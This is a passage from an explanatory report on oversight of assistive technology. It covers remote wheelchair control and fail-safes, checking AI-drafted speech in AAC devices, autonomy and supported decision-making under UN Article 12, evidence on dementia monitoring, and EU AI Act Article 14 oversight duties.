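A remote operator can help when a device gets stuck or its user becomes too tired or unwell to steer. People can operate machines at great distances. Zou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) report in *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* that a participant in California with paralysis in all four limbs used a brain implant to drive a car on a closed test site in Michigan. In *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates*, 15 people with profound motor deficits used a distant robot to take a standard test of arm function. Their median score was 3 out of 57 with their own arms and 17 with the robot.

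In those studies, the disabled person was the remote operator. If a carer takes over the wheelchair that someone is sitting in, a delay in the connection puts the rider at risk. The chair's stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time before it starts to brake, and *a* is how quickly it slows down. Take a speed of 1 metre per second and braking of 1 metre per second squared. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the carer reacts in 0.6 seconds and the command takes 0.2 seconds to return, the chair stops after 1.5 metres. A sensor on the chair that reacts in 0.1 seconds would stop it after 0.6 metres. To stop within the same distance, the carer would have to drive at less than half a metre per second.

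Remote operators are therefore better at choosing a route than at preventing collisions. A carer could steer Rosa's chair slowly around a fallen bin while the chair's own sensors checked for obstacles. The chair should show Rosa who is in control and let her stop it at any time. If she can respond, it should also prompt her for consent before the carer takes over. Whether a carer may ever overrule her depends on her rights as well as on engineering.

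Delays also vary. A frozen video may still show an empty corridor after someone has stepped into it. The chair should check the age of each command and slow down or stop if the connection lags, rather than rely on the operator to notice.

### When the connection fails

The feeding robot that Nanavati and colleagues built can stop on its own. Its software stops a movement if the force on the fork exceeds a limit. Near the face, the limit is 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. A separate program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and emergency stop are connected and that nobody has pressed the stop. If the robot does not receive an "all clear" for half a second, it stops moving.

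Cables connect the emergency button and the arm to the robot's laptop, so the user can stop the robot even if the wireless network fails and the app's pause button no longer works. The force sensor sends its readings wirelessly, but the arm stops whenever a safety signal is lost, including the "all clear" that goes missing if the sensor disconnects.

The faster a device moves, the sooner it must stop. *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction* tested a hand exoskeleton that users closed with brain signals and stopped by looking briefly to one side. Its safety criterion allowed 2 seconds for the hand to stop. A wheelchair moving at 1 metre per second would travel 2 metres in that time, and even with the feeding robot's half-second delay, it would roll 50 cm before it began to brake.

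A wheelchair, robot arm or exoskeleton needs checks that work without a connection: a stop control that the user can physically operate, limits on force or collisions, and a timer that detects missing signals. The user also needs another way to call for help, because a wheelchair that has stopped safely may still leave its rider stranded.

Stopping immediately is not always safe, however. A wheelchair that loses its connection halfway across a road should let the rider drive on, or finish crossing slowly if its sensors show that the way is clear. An exoskeleton that supports a standing person must not go limp. Two of the people in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study could barely move their necks, so the robot had to place the food inside their mouths. If it froze with the fork in their mouths, they could not pull away, so it would need to back out slowly or at least let a carer push the arm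 aside.

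## How can AI-written speech be checked without taking over what the person says?

When AAC software misjudges what someone wants to say, it may still produce a perfectly good sentence that the listener has no reason to doubt. This makes the mistake harder to notice than when a wheelchair's software misjudges where its rider wants to go, because everyone can see the chair go the wrong way.

Many AAC users take that risk because composing a message is so slow. According to *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (Lacosse, Tano and McNamee, 2026), people speak at about 150 words a minute but type with their eyes at roughly ten. Some people manage only two, according to *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026).

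### How language models enter AAC

The simplest use is word prediction, where the device guesses the next letter or word and the user accepts the guess or keeps typing. Frisch and colleagues cite *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) as evidence that large language models can improve these guesses. A wrong guess does little harm because the user sees each word as it appears.

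With expansion, the user types a few words, or just the first letter of each word, and the software writes the whole sentence. Suggested replies go further: the device listens to the other person and drafts an answer before the user has typed anything. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, simulated this by giving ChatGPT one side of a chat about rain and a pub crawl. ChatGPT wrote convincing replies for the other side without any input from a user.

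Language models also correct decoded brain signals. The man with ALS who used an implant at home communicated partly through decoded speech. Devices of this kind typically estimate which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model helps to choose the likeliest sentence. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{signal}) \propto P(\text{signal} \mid \text{sentence}) \times P(\text{sentence}),$$

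where the first factor on the right is how well the sentence fits the brain signal, and the second is how likely the model thinks anyone is to say it. Suppose a man tries to say "I can't eat this," and the signal fits those words 1.5 times as well as "I can eat this." If the model considers the second sentence three times as likely, the device will tell his carer that he can eat it. The weaker the signal, the more the output reflects what people usually say.

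### A fluent sentence can be the wrong one

Expansion has the same weakness. Suppose a friend asks Nadia, who types with her eyes, whether to visit the next day. She enters "tired visit tomorrow," and her device writes, "I'm tired today, but I'd love a visit tomorrow." She meant "I'm too tired for a visit tomorrow." The device's sentence is friendly and grammatical, and it includes all three of her words, but if she lets it through, her friend will come for a visit she meant to decline.

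First letters are even more ambiguous. Lacosse and colleagues give the example of h-w-t-g-o-a-p, which could stand for "he wanted to go out and play" or "how we think governs our actual perception." They tested whether Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, could recover sentences from such abbreviations. When the prompt described the situation, the model's five suggestions included one with the right meaning up to 88% of the time, about twice as often as without that context.

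This was a simulation without AAC users, and the researchers used another AI model to judge whether the meanings matched. The prompts also stated the speaker's purpose and emotion, which a real device would have to infer or get from the user. When the researchers left out these details and how explicit the speaker was being, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

Even at 88%, all five suggestions would be wrong for about one sentence in eight. Nadia would then need about 40 seconds to type her seven-word sentence in full, but could accept a close but wrong suggestion with a single selection. That difference gives her a strong reason to let the device say something she didn't quite mean.

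### What AAC users did with the suggestions

In an early study, *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave et al., 2023), 12 AAC users tried live suggestions for extending short replies, answering questions about their lives and requesting help. They thought the suggestions could save time and effort, but wanted them to match their own style.

In *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2024) studied jokes, which often fail if they come late. They interviewed seven AAC users, five of whom then tried four interfaces for making witty comments. One interface wrote a joke automatically from the conversation. The others let users steer the joke by choosing keywords or parts of the conversation.

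The study concludes that AAC users will trade some control for speed when timing is critical, but the evidence is weak. One of the five participants did not get to try the automatic version, and another ignored its suggestions, probably because his on-screen keyboard covered them. A third participant asked for new jokes at least 24 times, used three after editing them, and otherwise typed their own. The remaining two liked the automatic version best for its simplicity, and one of them said of the AI, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it."

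A more personal model might influence its user less. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela et al., 2025) describes how Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC for over a decade, trained a model on seven months of his own messages and then used it for three months. He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages (2.3%), and often took just one word. He averaged 42 words a minute with suggestions and 31 without, but his speed varied too much for this to be strong evidence that suggestions made him faster. He types on an ordinary phone keyboard, so someone who types with their eyes might accept far more suggestions.

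The model handled his mixture of English and Argentine Spanish well. But it included references to his religious background in professional settings. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." Once, the model added a detail about a research method that he had not planned to mention, and he kept it because it was accurate.

A person may accept a sentence that does not sound like them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), a study of essay writing rather than AAC, people who relied heavily on a language model said their essays were less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the results as people who wrote without one.

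### Why a reviewer cannot check intention

A second person could check Ana's medicine label because the right answer was on the bottle, but only Nadia knows what she wants to say. A reviewer could notice a spelling mistake, a dose that differs from her prescription, or a payment that would empty her bank account. But the reviewer can't tell from the text whether she wants a visit, and changing the sentence to what she "must have meant" would replace the device's guess with the reviewer's. A close relative may guess better than a stranger, but is likely to be wrong when Nadia changes her mind or wants to say something out of character.

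People don't always have a complete sentence in mind before they speak, and they often borrow words from each other. Griffiths and colleagues point out that children learning to use AAC may still be working out what they think. A polished, adult-sounding sentence written by AI could take away their chance to do so.

A fair standard is that the user understands an AI-written sentence and can reject it almost as easily as they can accept it. Requiring them to have thought of every word in advance would be too strict.

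### Facilitated communication

Facilitated communication, a technique from the history of AAC, is a serious warning about helpers becoming too involved in producing a message. A helper called a facilitator holds or steadies the hand of a person who cannot speak, often an autistic person, over a keyboard or letter board. The Australian educator Rosemary Crossley developed the technique in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, an American professor of education, popularised it in the United States around 1990. The technique produced fluent messages from people who were assumed to have little language.

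Researchers checked who was writing the messages with message-passing tests, which give the disabled person information that the facilitator lacks. For example, the person might see a picture of a key while the facilitator sees a cup. If the typed answer is "key," it must have come from the person, whereas "cup" came from the facilitator. According to Griffiths and colleagues, controlled tests have overwhelmingly found that the facilitator is the author, and successive reviews have discredited the technique. The American Psychological Association and the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication are among those that advise against it or prohibit its use.

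Many facilitators believed they were only helping. People can make small guiding movements without noticing, as they do with a Ouija board. The consequences could be severe, since some messages accused relatives of sexual abuse.

A facilitator's sincerity, closeness to the user and confidence in the message are therefore poor evidence of who wrote it. Asking the user "Did you mean that?" doesn't help either if the same facilitator guides the answer. A layer of human oversight can protect the user's authorship only if the user has a way to disagree that the helper does not control.

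Griffiths and colleagues argue that some uses of language models resemble facilitated communication. In one example, a helper tells ChatGPT that a user lives in Mansfield and likes Marvel comics and Manchester City, and it produces small talk on these subjects. The user may hold the views it expresses, or the helper may only think so. Professionals can also narrow what a person can say. *Helping or Homogenizing?* (2025) found that trainee speech therapists became more efficient and confident using AI to set up AAC vocabulary, but they relied on it too much and the options became more alike.

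The comparison does not apply to people who type independently and choose their own words. They already face unfair suspicion. In *I did not know people talk without thinking about it* (Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues, 2026), one man says that people asked him after major speeches how the "so called machine" knew what to say. Researchers should test the software before release so that its users don't have to keep proving that they wrote their own words.

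### A message-passing test for AI

Such a test could show Nadia one of four pictures without letting her device or her listener see which. She describes it with the device's help, and the listener guesses which of the four she saw. A listener guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time, and would get at least seven out of ten rounds right in only about one in 285 sessions.

The researchers would then feed the device misleading context, such as a conversation about one of the other pictures. If Nadia's messages drift towards that picture, the software is overriding her, much as the facilitator's knowledge of the cup overrode the key. The researchers should also let the device write with no input from her. If the listener still does better than chance, something other than Nadia's input is revealing the picture, and her earlier success is weaker evidence.

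Frisch and colleagues propose related measures, such as giving people a specific idea to communicate and checking whether the listener understands it. They also suggest asking people to write things the software will probably handle badly. But jokes and political opinions have no right answer to check against, as a picture does. For everyday speech, Frisch and colleagues suggest that users review their own logs and rate how accurate the AI-assisted sentences were and how much control they kept. The essay study suggests asking separately whether a sentence sounded like the user, because people can be satisfied with writing that has lost their voice.

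### Four ways to check a sentence

| Check | What Nadia does | Added time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before speaking | Reads the sentence, then selects "speak" | A few seconds | She settles for a near miss |
| Marking AI-added words | Looks at the highlighted words, such as "I'd love" | Very little | She stops noticing the highlights |
| Correction afterwards | Selects "That's not what I meant" and tries again | None unless there is an error | Her friend has already acted on it |
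| Confirmation by a second route | Answers again without the language model | Seconds to a minute or more | She is tired, or a helper influences her answer |

Users should, by default, approve whole sentences before they are spoken, but this works only if they understand the draft. Someone who can't read could hear it through an earpiece first. Drafts also need to be private. Weinberg shows people his phone as he types, and some mistook the AI's suggestions for his own words before he had accepted anything. Hiding the screen prevents this but slows the conversation, because listeners can no longer read along.

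Highlighting on the user's own screen is easy to add and would help Nadia spot the invented enthusiasm. It is harder to decide whether listeners should also see the marks. Beneteau and colleagues interviewed nine AAC users, none of whom used AI to generate their speech, and recommend making the origin of synthetic speech clear. One participant's bank had hung up on him because its staff thought he was an AI. A label based on the sound of the voice would make this worse, since he speaks his own words through a synthetic voice. Any label should show who chose the words. In casual conversation, it seems fairer to let the user decide whether to display it, because listeners may take a marked sentence less seriously.

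Correcting mistakes afterwards suits small talk, where they are usually easy to repair. It works less well in meetings, which may end before an AAC user finishes typing. Some of Beneteau's participants follow up by email, which one called "my best friend." A log would make mistakes easier to find, but it can change what people say. While recording his messages, Weinberg swore less, avoided some jokes, and once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. Users should be able to pause or delete a log.

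For consent, money and medical choices, the user should confirm the decision without using the language model. Before a bank transfer, Nadia could type the amount and the recipient's name with suggestions turned off. Before a medical procedure, she could answer "Do you want this?" and "Do you want to refuse this?" by looking up for yes and down for no. If the staff misread one of the looks, her answers will seem to contradict each other, so they will know to ask again.

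The person asking should not steer her hand or gaze, and ideally should have no stake in the answer. A banker or nurse can then check consequential details, such as the account number or the dose. Her legal capacity to make the decision is a separate question. Confirming every sentence this way would be exhausting, so services should reserve confirmation for decisions that are hard to undo.

### Who sets the pace

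Some AAC users feel that slow speech threatens their identity more than AI's choice of words does. In Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn’t Wait*, AAC user Gavin Clifton writes that the person who built every sentence letter by letter while the banter moved on "wasn't the authentic me." He uses an AI tool that turns a few keywords into relaxed conversation, and argues that "timing is not a decoration on a personality." He also writes songs slowly with other people, without using AI to compose them, and wants to decide for himself when to be fast.

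This is a strong argument against requiring exact wording all the time. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) likewise includes taking part on time in its description of agency in AAC, along with remaining the author and being recognisable as oneself. But preferences differ. Of the seven people interviewed about humour, four put expressiveness ahead of timing and three put timing first. One of Beneteau's participants did not want AI at all because she wanted to use her own words.

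AAC users also complain that others are making these choices for them. In *Techno-ethics, AI and AAC*, Moulam (2026) argues that AI development is sidelining AAC users. She warns that predicted replies may give vulnerable users answers they wouldn't have chosen, and that these users may misunderstand an opt-in button or press it by accident. A mainstream language model might also make disabled people spell out more of what they want to say. An AI voice that needs a subscription or an internet connection could leave someone without a voice.

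*Discussing future AAC* describes a panel of AAC users that met partly because its organisers felt media predictions about brain-to-speech implants were stifling debate about other futures. Clifton asks people who debate AI in AAC to notice who usually takes part.

Frisch and colleagues suggest different prediction modes for friends, job interviews and doctors. The user should be able to choose the mode and switch it off, and letter-by-letter typing with a basic voice should keep working without the internet. When Weinberg went camping without a phone signal, he had to turn the suggestions off but could still type.

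## When does oversight take decisions away from the user?

Weinberg could switch off his suggestions whenever he liked, but a man with cognitive impairment in Meng and colleagues' interviews could not change the time of a reminder without a second person's face check. Whoever added the check probably wanted to stop him from missing something important, but it also took away his control over his own reminders.

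Any layer that can delay, report or refuse a decision has some power over the user. People disagree about whether this reduces the user's autonomy, partly because "autonomy" has several meanings, and one check can increase autonomy in some senses while reducing it in others.

### Ability, freedom and one's own values

A man who can't find his way home lacks the ability to go out alone. If he knows the way but his daughter has locked the door, he lacks freedom from interference. If he goes to a shop because an app keeps recommending it, he is able and free to go, but he may not be acting on his own values.

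O'Brolcháin (2018), in *Autonomy Benefits and Risks of Assistive Technologies*, similarly divides the autonomy of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities into knowledge, authenticity (being the source of one's own actions) and liberty (having rights over oneself). A device can strengthen all three. If it explains road signals, its user may be able to walk around a city alone. If it reminds her that she wanted to eat more healthily, it may help her resist a cake. People who can communicate their preferences also have a stronger case for making more of their own decisions.

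The same functions can go wrong, because simplified information may mislead and any menu steers its user towards some of the options. Software meant to discover a person's preferences may instead create them. If the person has a profound impairment, others may be unable to tell whether the device has made a mistake or the person has changed their mind. Some philosophers hold that people act autonomously if they endorse the values behind their choices, wherever those values came from. O'Brolcháin replies that a device could also nudge people into endorsing those values.

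These are arguments about what might happen, without data on how often it does. They also apply to everyone who uses a phone. O'Brolcháin cites the philosopher Leslie Francis, who points out that people without intellectual disabilities also use assistive devices, and that a choice made with one is no less the person's own. It would be unfair to doubt disabled people's choices on these grounds, but reasonable to ask who set the device's defaults.

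One layer of oversight can increase a user's ability while reducing their freedom. For *Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia* (Lariviere, Poland and colleagues, 2021), a researcher spent 208 hours observing ten people with dementia and their carers in England. One man, given the pseudonym William, had a GPS tracker from his council, which his daughter hoped would let him leave the house when he wished. One day he went without telling her to a market where he often ate Caribbean food. She had a call centre locate him, rang him for ten minutes until he answered, and told him to come home. He had already eaten lunch, and he took the bus back.

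The tracker may have made William's daughter more willing to let him go out alone, but it also allowed her to cut short an outing that was going well. The call centre could have kept most of the benefit by locating him only if he asked for help or stayed out later than he had planned.

### Support instead of substitution

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and to exercise them, for example by signing a contract. Mental capacity is a person's ability to make decisions, which differs between people and can change from day to day. Many legal systems let someone else decide for a person who lacks mental capacity.

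The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, rejects this practice in *General comment No. 1* (2014). It describes how states take away legal capacity because of a diagnosis, because a decision seems to have bad consequences, or because the person fails a test of understanding. The Committee objects to the test, which may look the fairest of the three, because states apply it in a discriminatory way and because those who apply it claim to be able to assess the inner workings of another person's mind.

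States must instead offer supported decision-making, which means helping people make and express their own decisions. A trusted friend might explain a form, or a bank might provide information in plain language. The person can refuse this support or end it at any time. If significant efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, the Committee asks for the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgement about the person's best interests. For example, if a woman who always hated being watched can no longer communicate, her family should give great weight to that dislike before they install a camera, even if a camera would reassure them.

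The Committee defines substituted decision-making by three elements: the law removes a person's capacity, even for one decision; someone other than that person can appoint the decision-maker; and the decisions follow the person's supposed best interests. The 2014 text joined these elements with "and," but the corrected text of the Committee's *General comment No. 1* (2018) uses "or," so a system now needs only one of them to count as substituted decision-making. An app that lets a daughter cancel her father's payments for his own good takes those decisions away from him, even though it does not change his legal status. The Committee also urges states to combat informal substitution.

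Legal scholars still disagree about how to apply Article 12 when someone faces serious danger, is under another person's influence or has no clear preferences. The Committee has kept to its position. In 2025 it asked North Korea to abolish guardianship and all other forms of substituted decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

### Risk, protection and the people who bear the consequences

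According to the Committee, even protection against undue influence must respect a person's right "to take risks and make mistakes." Disability advocates call this the dignity of risk. Adults without disabilities climb mountains, lend money to unreliable relatives and forget their medication, usually without being monitored. If disabled people must first prove that a choice is safe, they live under a stricter rule than everyone else and lose the chance to learn from mistakes. Each precaution can seem reasonable by itself because an accident is easier to picture than all the ordinary outings the precaution prevents.

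Mrs Archer, one of the women Lariviere and colleagues followed, lost her cooker after a fire she did not cause. Her granddaughter had started cooking at night and fallen asleep, then moved the hot pot to the worktop and gone back to bed. The cooker's automatic shut-off could not help once the pot was on the worktop. The housing manager decided to remove the cooker, and Mrs Archer's carer, a family friend, agreed. Mrs Archer repeatedly said she wanted to keep cooking, and wondered whether a care worker would "cook her food right." The manager also had a duty to the other residents, but could have asked overnight guests not to cook.

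The best argument for safeguards is that some people do not know they are taking a risk. Suppose a man tries to send £2,000 to a fraudster, believing he is paying his grandson's rent. Holding the payment until someone has called the grandson helps the man do what he wants. The Committee's position is compatible with this, since it counts deception and manipulation by a supporter as signs of undue influence and requires protection against them.

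A harder case is a woman who understands that a road is dangerous when someone tells her, but forgets within minutes, so explaining the danger does not protect her for long. Anyone would pull her back from a passing car, as they would a stranger. Locking her front door is much harder to justify, because it prevents every safe outing as well as the dangerous one.

Carers have claims of their own because they answer the alerts, lose sleep and may blame themselves if something goes wrong. This gives them good reason to limit what they do, but less reason to limit what the user does. For example, a daughter can refuse to answer alerts after midnight. The service should then find another responder or tell the user that nobody will come, so that the user can take this into account before going out. Neighbours who might be hurt in a fire have a different kind of claim, which does not depend on knowing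 better than the user what is good for her.

### What users, families and staff accept

Löbe and Petersen (2025), in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, interviewed 12 people with dementia, most at an early stage, and 15 family carers in Germany, using short comic strips to describe fictional devices. Participants generally liked the idea of a GPS bracelet, but many firmly rejected permanent tracking. Some people with dementia would accept less safety for more privacy, while some carers would restrict privacy for safety. One man predicted that a wearer who kept going somewhere forbidden would "certainly be reproached afterwards."

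Users and carers sometimes agreed. Some people with dementia were afraid to go out alone even with a bracelet. When they heard about a camera that detects negative emotions and alerts a carer, many carers joined people with dementia in defending the right to be angry. One carer thought a man might take clothing advice more readily from a smart hanger than from a person, because depending on other people can feel patronising. Most participants with dementia had never used such devices, so their views might change with experience.

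A Canadian study, *Stakeholder Perspectives on In-home Passive Remote Monitoring to Support Aging in Place*, found that people with sensors in their homes had few worries about privacy. One felt safer than when care workers had a key to everybody's door. Their families worried more about privacy, but thought that security and the chance to stay at home outweighed this concern. Monitoring can therefore feel like a gain in privacy if it replaces visits from strangers.

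*Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia* (Van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and Wouters, 2025) reviewed 31 studies and found that nursing home staff rated residents' safety above their freedom, possibly because they feared blame for accidents. Families often put safety above privacy and freedom of movement. Some managers also saw surveillance data as a defence against accusations of negligence, which would protect the home more than the resident. Residents liked knowing that staff would respond to an alarm, but they feared losing human contact and were more concerned about cameras than other devices.

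However, 17 of the 20 studies that covered residents relied at least partly on other people, such as nurses and relatives, to describe the residents' views. Residents' silence is also weak evidence of acceptance. *Distant Presence* (2026) cites interviews in which people with dementia were seldom aware of the technology, while their relatives felt it made life easier and safer.

Evidence about people with intellectual disabilities is thinner, and much of it concerns support by phone or video rather than monitoring. In *The Experiences of Outreach Support Staff*, some Dutch staff reported that people with mild intellectual disabilities did more for themselves and showed more self-determination during the COVID-19 pandemic. These were impressions of particular cases, and staff generally still preferred to meet people in person. In *‘If I Don’t Have My Support Worker in the Room…’*, a study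 of neurodivergent young adults, users were mostly negative about remote support, and some would rather have had no support than only remote contact. Replacing visits with a device may therefore deprive some people of help they value, even if it gives others more freedom.

### Does monitoring make people safer or more independent?

The best evidence on dementia comes from the ATTILA trial, reported in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021). Between 2013 and 2016, the researchers randomly assigned 495 people in England to a full or a basic package of equipment. The basic package contained at most smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm, while the full package could also include devices such as reminders and further safety sensors.

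The full package did not significantly extend the time people lived at home. After adjustment for how well people managed daily activities at the start, those with the full package moved into care at a 16% lower rate than those with the basic one, but the data were compatible with anything from 37% lower to 12% higher. The full package also did not seem to prevent falls, which the researchers recorded as serious adverse events for 86 people with the full package and 88 with the basic one.

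The reasons for moving into care did differ between the groups.

| Reason for moving into care | Full package | Basic package |
|---|---|---|
| Could not manage daily activities | 14 | 29 |
| Wandering | 5 | 13 |
| Concerns about safety | 12 | 4 |

Howard and colleagues suggest that the equipment may have made people more aware of safety problems and so shortened their time at home. If so, monitoring intended to keep people at home gave others a reason to move them out. But the numbers are small, and chance could explain the pattern.

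People with the full package also rated their own quality of life lower. Over two years, the difference was 0.105 quality-adjusted life years, or a little over five weeks in full health. Carers' ratings showed no such difference, which is a reason to ask users directly. However, many of the users' own ratings were missing.

The installed equipment often did not match the needs that assessors had identified, and the devices are now old. The trial therefore cannot show that well-chosen modern devices would fail, but it is evidence against the assumption that more monitoring automatically gives people more independence.

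The question remains open for more recent services. Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, studied three English councils that used home sensors and software to detect changes in people's routines. Participants thought that the sensors increased independence and safety, but evidence of these effects was limited. The researchers interviewed 51 staff and other professionals and 16 family carers, but only three users.

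Monitoring can also change the care a person receives. After one man in the study by Lariviere and colleagues got a fall detector, his son visited less at weekends and phoned instead. Another man's daughter took comfort from an app that showed him moving around the house. The researcher rarely saw him leave his chair, but did see his dog jump up in front of the sensor. If the daughter had visited less because of the app, she would have lost her best chance of discovering the mistake.

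### An aid for medicine, payments and going out

Suppose Ruth is 76, has mild dementia and lives alone. She thinks clearly most mornings but gets confused some afternoons. An AI aid on her phone connects to her pill dispenser, her bank account and a map. Her daughter Emma lives an hour away. Ruth has also asked her friend Leo, who has no financial interest in her decisions, to review certain cases. One morning, when Ruth is thinking clearly, the three of them agree on these rules.

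| Decision | Who is informed | Who may delay it | Who may refuse it | How Ruth can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking medicine | Emma, if Ruth misses a heart tablet and does not respond to two reminders | The dispenser, if Ruth requests the same dose twice | Ruth can refuse any dose, and the pharmacist can refuse to supply an unsafe one | She can call the pharmacist, then her doctor |
| Making a payment | Leo, if it is over £200 and goes to someone new | The aid, for up to 24 hours | The bank, under the fraud rules that apply to all customers | She can ask Leo for help, then complain to the bank |
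| Going out | Emma, if Ruth asks for help, or is late and does not reply | Nobody | Nobody | She can stop sharing her location, or ask Leo to speak to Emma |

The medicine rule allows a delay because a second dose could do harm within hours, and the dispenser has a record of a first dose that Ruth may have forgotten. The dispenser shows her when she took the first tablet and offers to call the pharmacist. If she decides to skip a tablet because it would make her need the toilet on a long bus ride, the aid tells her about any serious risk and accepts her decision. It does not tell Emma about missed vitamins.

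One afternoon, Ruth tries to send £600 to a roofer who has just knocked on her door. The aid holds the payment, explains why and sends Leo the name and amount. Leo calls and asks Ruth what the money is for before he gives his opinion. If she still wants to pay the next morning, the aid releases the payment, even if Leo thinks the price is too high. An honest roofer may have to wait a day, and Ruth may find the call embarrassing. If the roofer is a fraudster and keeps pressuring her overnight, the delay may not be enough, so the bank still needs its own checks.

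Nobody has to approve Ruth's walks. She tells the aid when she expects to be back. If she is late, it asks whether she needs help, and it sends Emma her location only if she does not answer within 15 minutes. Emma can offer to collect her or call for help, but has agreed not to use the location to order Ruth home. Ruth could be lost for some time before anyone finds out. She has accepted this risk, and the arrangement will work only if Emma can accept the risk too.

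Ruth must also be able to appeal when she is confused, so she should not have to remember the rules or search through menus. A button marked "I disagree" could connect her to the right person and show that person what the aid did and why.

### Where the remedies fail

Ruth's rules depend on her being able to choose how much oversight she has. The American Foundation for the Blind recommends controls that let users decide how companies use their data, and an easy way to switch to a human agent for sensitive matters. Users may also find solutions that designers would miss. One man in the study by Lariviere and colleagues had a device that played a reminder to lock the front door. The message annoyed his family, so he turned it off but left the device by the door, where seeing it still reminded him.

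But a choice means little if the alternative is worse. If Emma tells Ruth that she must accept a camera or move into a care home, Ruth has not freely chosen the camera. Refusing one device can also lead to monitoring by another. A woman in the same study tore out her bed sensor's cable, and her son used security cameras to watch the rooms where she lived.

Users also need to know what they are agreeing to. *Disability 4.0* (De Micco, Tambone and colleagues, 2024) lists ten things that doctors should explain before a patient uses robotics or AI in rehabilitation, including the system's possible errors, the limits of human control over it and what happens if the person and the AI disagree. Ruth is unlikely to remember ten explanations from one meeting, so the aid should repeat the relevant one when she needs it, such as when it holds a payment.

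Ruth might become confused one afternoon and switch off a safeguard she wanted that morning. The maker could try to detect her confusion from how she speaks or types. Suppose she is confused during 10 out of 100 decisions, and the software flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. It would flag 8 confused decisions and 9 clear ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. Using these warnings to overrule her would also automate the kind of test the Committee rejects. The aid could instead ask the question again in simpler words, or suggest waiting until the morning.

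Advance instructions let Ruth decide while she is thinking clearly. The Committee supports them and says the person should choose when an instruction starts and stops applying, without an assessment of mental capacity. Ruth could therefore pick a trigger the aid can observe, such as three attempts to pay the same person in one day.

Instructions become difficult when Ruth later wants something else. Suppose in March she asks the aid to stop her from going out after dark, but in November she wants to visit a neighbour at five o'clock, when it is dark. The March instruction may reflect her considered values, but enforcing it would restrict her freedom now, and her values may have changed. The Committee describes advance planning as a way to guide others when a person may be unable to communicate their wishes. In November, Ruth can communicate hers, so the aid should remind her of the instruction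 and let her go. If she has asked in advance for a short delay on large payments, enforcing it is easier to defend because she can still pay the next day.

Time limits can stop temporary monitoring from becoming permanent. Under Article 12, measures that affect how people exercise their legal capacity must apply for the shortest time possible and be subject to regular independent review. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (2025) suggests that video monitoring might be acceptable for a short period in specific circumstances, such as a risk of self-harm. A six-week limit suits someone recovering from an operation better than someone with dementia, who may need more help when the limit expires than when the monitoring began. Families may also start renewing the monitoring without thinking about it. For Ruth, cameras and location sharing could stop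 unless she renews them, while the dispenser keeps recording doses unless she switches the recording off.

A reviewer Ruth has chosen has more legitimacy than a relative who simply takes over. But the person she trusts most may be in the best position to exploit her. The Committee says that she must be able to end the arrangement at any time, and that others must be able to challenge a supporter who ignores her wishes. These protections can conflict if a fraudster persuades her to dismiss Leo when she is confused. The service could end Leo's access immediately, then have an independent advocate ask her a few days later whether she still wants this and who suggested it. Some people have nobody to name, and the Committee expects states to help them find support.

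Removing layers that catch little would give users back some privacy and time, but one person's records may not show which layers those are. Suppose Ruth goes out 300 times in a year and never has an emergency. If the chance of an emergency on each outing were *p*, the chance of a year without one would be

$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

This is still about 5% when *p* is 1%, so the quiet year cannot rule out a risk of one emergency in 100 outings, or about three a year. A provider could get a better estimate by combining data from many users, though an average might not fit Ruth as her dementia progresses. She knows much more about how the check burdens her, including how it feels when Emma can find out where she is. If the evidence of benefit remains this uncertain, Ruth should decide whether to keep the check.

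## What does the law require, and who answers for a failure?

Ruth can decide who checks her payments, but she can't inspect the software in her pill dispenser or force its maker to fix it. Regulators and courts can, and they form the compliance layer, which was empty in Gaube and colleagues' insulin case. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they cover fewer assistive devices than one might expect, and as of December 2026 they do not yet bind anyone.

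### What Article 14 asks for

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its current text, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. The maker must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Overseers must be free to disregard, override or reverse any output, or not to use the system at all. They also need a stop button or similar control that halts the system "in a safe state," which would rule out a device that freezes halfway across a road.

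The Act divides oversight duties between the maker, which it calls the provider, and the deployer, the organisation or professional that uses the system. The maker builds in safeguards where technically feasible and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must also assign competent people to oversee the system and support them, as Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues explain in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (2026), a study of software that reads prostate scans. For example, the maker might supply a stop button, and the hospital would train nurses to use it.

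This division works less well at home. The Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. A woman who buys her own device therefore has no legal duty to oversee it, and neither does her son who answers its alerts. That is fair to them, but unless a clinic or care company deploys the device, nobody has to train an overseer or make sure there is one.

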